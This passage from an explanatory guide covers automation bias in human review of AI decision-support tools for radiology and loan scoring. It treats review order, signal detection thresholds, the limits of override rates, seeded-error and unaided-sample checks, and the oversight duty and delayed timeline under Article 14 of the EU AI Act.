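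| Cost of accepting wrong advice, compared with rejecting right advice | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.4 times | Accept every verdict |
| 2.4 to 5.3 times | Advice-first review |
| More than 5.3 times | Unaided-first review |

The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly defines oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. It warns that adding a person to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. An organisation may have other reasons to keep a person involved, such as a legal duty or an applicant's wish for someone to appeal to, but it should not then claim that the review reduces errors.

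With 48 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the break-even figure of 5.3 runs from roughly 2 to 12, if the estimates of 7 and 25 points are independent. A hospital that considers a missed error 20 times as serious as a wrongful rejection can act on the result, but one that considers it five times as serious should probably keep its current training order or run a larger trial.

The hospital could also limit the unaided-first order to scans that the tool often misreads. If the tool is right on only 70% of scans with dense breast tissue, for example, these users would make 19 errors instead of 22 on every 100 such scans. The hospital should check this estimate on those scans, since people may follow advice more or less readily when a scan is hard to read.

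### Why users may be less careful after the trial

A test with ten wrong verdicts in 100 scans may have a much higher error rate than the tool has in daily use. People who expect few errors reasonably need stronger evidence before rejecting a verdict, so they catch a smaller share of the errors.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of the size of this effect. Take a user with a d' of 2, who is fairly good at telling wrong verdicts from right ones, knows the tool's error rate and considers both kinds of mistake equally serious. The best evidence threshold for challenging a verdict is:

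c = ln(share of right verdicts ÷ share of wrong verdicts) ÷ d'

| Verdicts that are wrong | Wrong verdicts that the user challenges | Right verdicts that the user challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The user's skill is the same in every row. If a tester made half the tool's verdicts wrong, this user would challenge 84% of the errors, and the tester might promise the hospital that radiologists catch five errors in six. If the tool were wrong once in 100 cases, the same user would challenge one error in ten.

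Real users do not adjust this precisely. Manzey and colleagues, for example, found no increase in commission errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses. Users who consider a missed error more serious than a needless challenge will also keep a lower threshold. If they consider it 19 times as serious, the best threshold with 5% wrong verdicts is the same as in the top row, and they should again catch 84% of the errors.

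A test with many errors is still useful for comparing two forms or two orders of answering, because both groups face the same error rate. The difference between the groups may change in daily work, however, and the hospital needs measurements from that work to support any claim about how many errors people will catch there.

### Why an override rate is not enough

The easiest figure to collect in daily work is the override rate, the share of cases in which the final answer differs from the tool's advice. The rate alone doesn't show whether people are judging independently or rubber-stamping the advice, though managers may take a high rate as a sign of the first and a low rate as a sign of the second. For example, two very different changes could cause the rate to fall from 6% to 3% after a software update, as these invented figures per 1,000 cases show.

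| | Tool errors | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Override rate | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 50 | 10 | 6% | 40 |
| After it, if the tool has improved | 40 | 25 | 5 | 3% | 20 |
| After it, if users check less | 80 | 20 | 10 | 3% | 70 |

The override rate is the same in the middle and last rows. In the middle row, users catch the same share of errors as before, and patients are safer. In the last row, users catch 25% of the errors instead of 63%, and final errors rise from 40 to 70.

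The override rate is more informative if the hospital also knows how often the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and users override it in 0.5%, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. But an override rate of 2% would not show that they catch every error, because every override might reject a correct verdict. A target for overrides would make the rate useless even as a rough signal, since staff could meet the target by rejecting verdicts at random.

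### Checks that show more than overrides

An organisation can run three checks on a small share of its cases. Together, they can show whether people catch errors, whether they can still do the work alone and how many errors get through.

#### Seeded errors in the normal queue

The most direct check is to place a wrong verdict in the queue now and then and record whether the user accepts it. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar option, "mystery shopping" exercises that give human reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful.

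A careless check could harm a patient or an applicant, so it needs safeguards:

- Use closed cases with a confirmed outcome and no identifying details. Never put a false verdict on a live case.
- Make the software block any letter, treatment or entry in a person's record that would result from a seeded case, and test the block before starting.
- Tell users about the error as soon as they submit their answer, and point out the evidence against the verdict.
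- Tell all staff in advance that seeded errors will appear, though not when.
- Use the results to improve the tool and the training, and not to punish individuals.
- Give one person the power to suspend the check when the workload is high.

The number of seeded errors should stay small, both to save time and to keep errors from becoming much more common than usual. Suppose 20 radiologists each read 200 scans a week and the tool is wrong on two of those scans. One seeded error per person per week would give 260 answers in three months. If the radiologists accepted 40% of the wrong verdicts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 51%, assuming a within-person correlation of 0.2. That is precise enough to notice a serious decline, but not to rank individual radiologists, who would each have seen only 13 seeded errors.

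The seeded cases also need to be replaced regularly. Peh and colleagues point out that a test item no longer measures the same thing once it circulates among candidates. Radiologists who recognise a seeded scan from last month will catch the error without reading the scan.

#### A rotating sample of unaided cases

In a small random sample of cases, the software can hide the advice until the user has given a final answer. The sample should rotate, so that over a few months it covers every user and every common type of case. If the sample is 1% of cases, each radiologist would read two scans a week without the tool, and the group of 20 would read 520 in three months.

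These answers show whether users' unaided skill is declining, particularly on the kinds of scan that the tool tends to misread. They also provide an up-to-date baseline for measuring the tool's benefit. If unaided accuracy is 85% and aided accuracy is 93%, the tool still adds eight percentage points. Without the sample, the tool's good results could hide a decline in users' own skill until the tool failed or was out of service.

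Patients should not lose the benefit of the tool because their scan is in the sample. The software can store the verdict, reveal it after the radiologist answers and send any disagreement to a second reader before anyone acts. The radiologist's initial answer still counts as unaided. If possible, radiologists should not know beforehand that a second reader may review the scan, because they might read less carefully.

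#### Review of accepted and overridden advice

A review should draw random samples of both overrides and acceptances. Organisations tend to look at overrides because each one is a visible disagreement, but the errors that automation bias causes are among the acceptances.

Suppose a bank's loan officers handle 10,000 applications in three months, accepting the tool's rating on 9,600 and overriding it on 400. Senior officers review a random 300 of the acceptances and 100 of the overrides.

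| | Cases | Reviewed | Tool's rating was wrong | Estimate for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating accepted | 9,600 | 300 | 9 (3%) | 288 wrong ratings accepted |
| Rating overridden | 400 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 240 wrong ratings overridden |

The tool was wrong in about 528 cases, and the officers caught 240 of them, or 45%. If the bank had reviewed only the overrides, it would have learned that most were justified but missed the larger number of wrong ratings that officers accepted. The 45% estimate is rough because it rests on nine errors found in the sample of acceptances. Even ignoring the uncertainty about overrides, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 65%, so the bank should enlarge that sample first.

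The senior officers should judge each file without seeing the tool's rating or the first officer's answer, because both could bias them in the same way. They should rely on the evidence in the file as well as on later events, because a refused applicant has no chance to repay, so the bank's repayment records cannot show that a refusal was wrongful.

The ICO's guidance recommends logging reviewers' decisions, including what they considered and how they challenged or overrode the automated decision. It also recommends a process for overturning decisions when a reviewer turns out to be unreliable. The review of acceptances can work only if the log holds the same details for acceptances as for overrides.

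The organisation should decide in advance which results will lead to action. For example, it might review the form and the training if users accept more than half of the seeded errors two quarters in a row. It should also repeat its tests after every major update to the tool. Peh and colleagues advise test designers to re-estimate the AI floor whenever the model changes. Similarly, what users have learned about the old version's errors may not apply to the new one.

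### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, addresses automation bias. Under Article 14, on human oversight, providers (the organisations that develop these systems or put them on the market) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

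The article's fourth paragraph lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One item is to stay aware that people may follow the system's output automatically or trust it too much, a tendency that the text calls automation bias. The article stresses this for systems that give information or recommendations for decisions by people, which is what decision-support tools do. Overseers must also be able to:

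- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The duty in Article 14 concerns awareness. The article sets no limit on how much wrong advice users may accept, does not mention the rejection of correct advice and does not prescribe a test. It is doubtful that an on-screen warning is enough, because general warnings and AI courses have not reliably stopped people from following errors. The article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a trial or a record of seeded errors would be much better evidence of this than a warning.

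*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the article's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider may supply a well-designed screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must handle in a day. The paper also examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. An inspector can more easily check whether a warning exists than whether a loan officer is still aware of it on the 150th application of the day.

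The article requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. When such a system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification protects against automation bias only if the second person does not defer to the first or to the system.

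A bank or hospital cannot avoid these rules by having a person make the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

#### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it days before that date. The amendments did not change its wording.

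| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

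The loan officer's scoring system would fall under the first date, and the radiologists' tool probably under the second. Under the broad exemption for existing systems, a supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a scoring system before the first date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A private bank could therefore use such a system for years without Article 14 applying to it.

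The rules for products may also change again. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit several requirements, including Article 14, where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Under the amendments, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

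A weaker duty, already in force, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended text adds that they need not guarantee any particular level. A short course could satisfy this duty without making anyone better at catching errors.

The European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A system that meets the official "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the others were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for human oversight yet, and will have to decide for themselves what evidence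 would show that people can oversee their system effectively.
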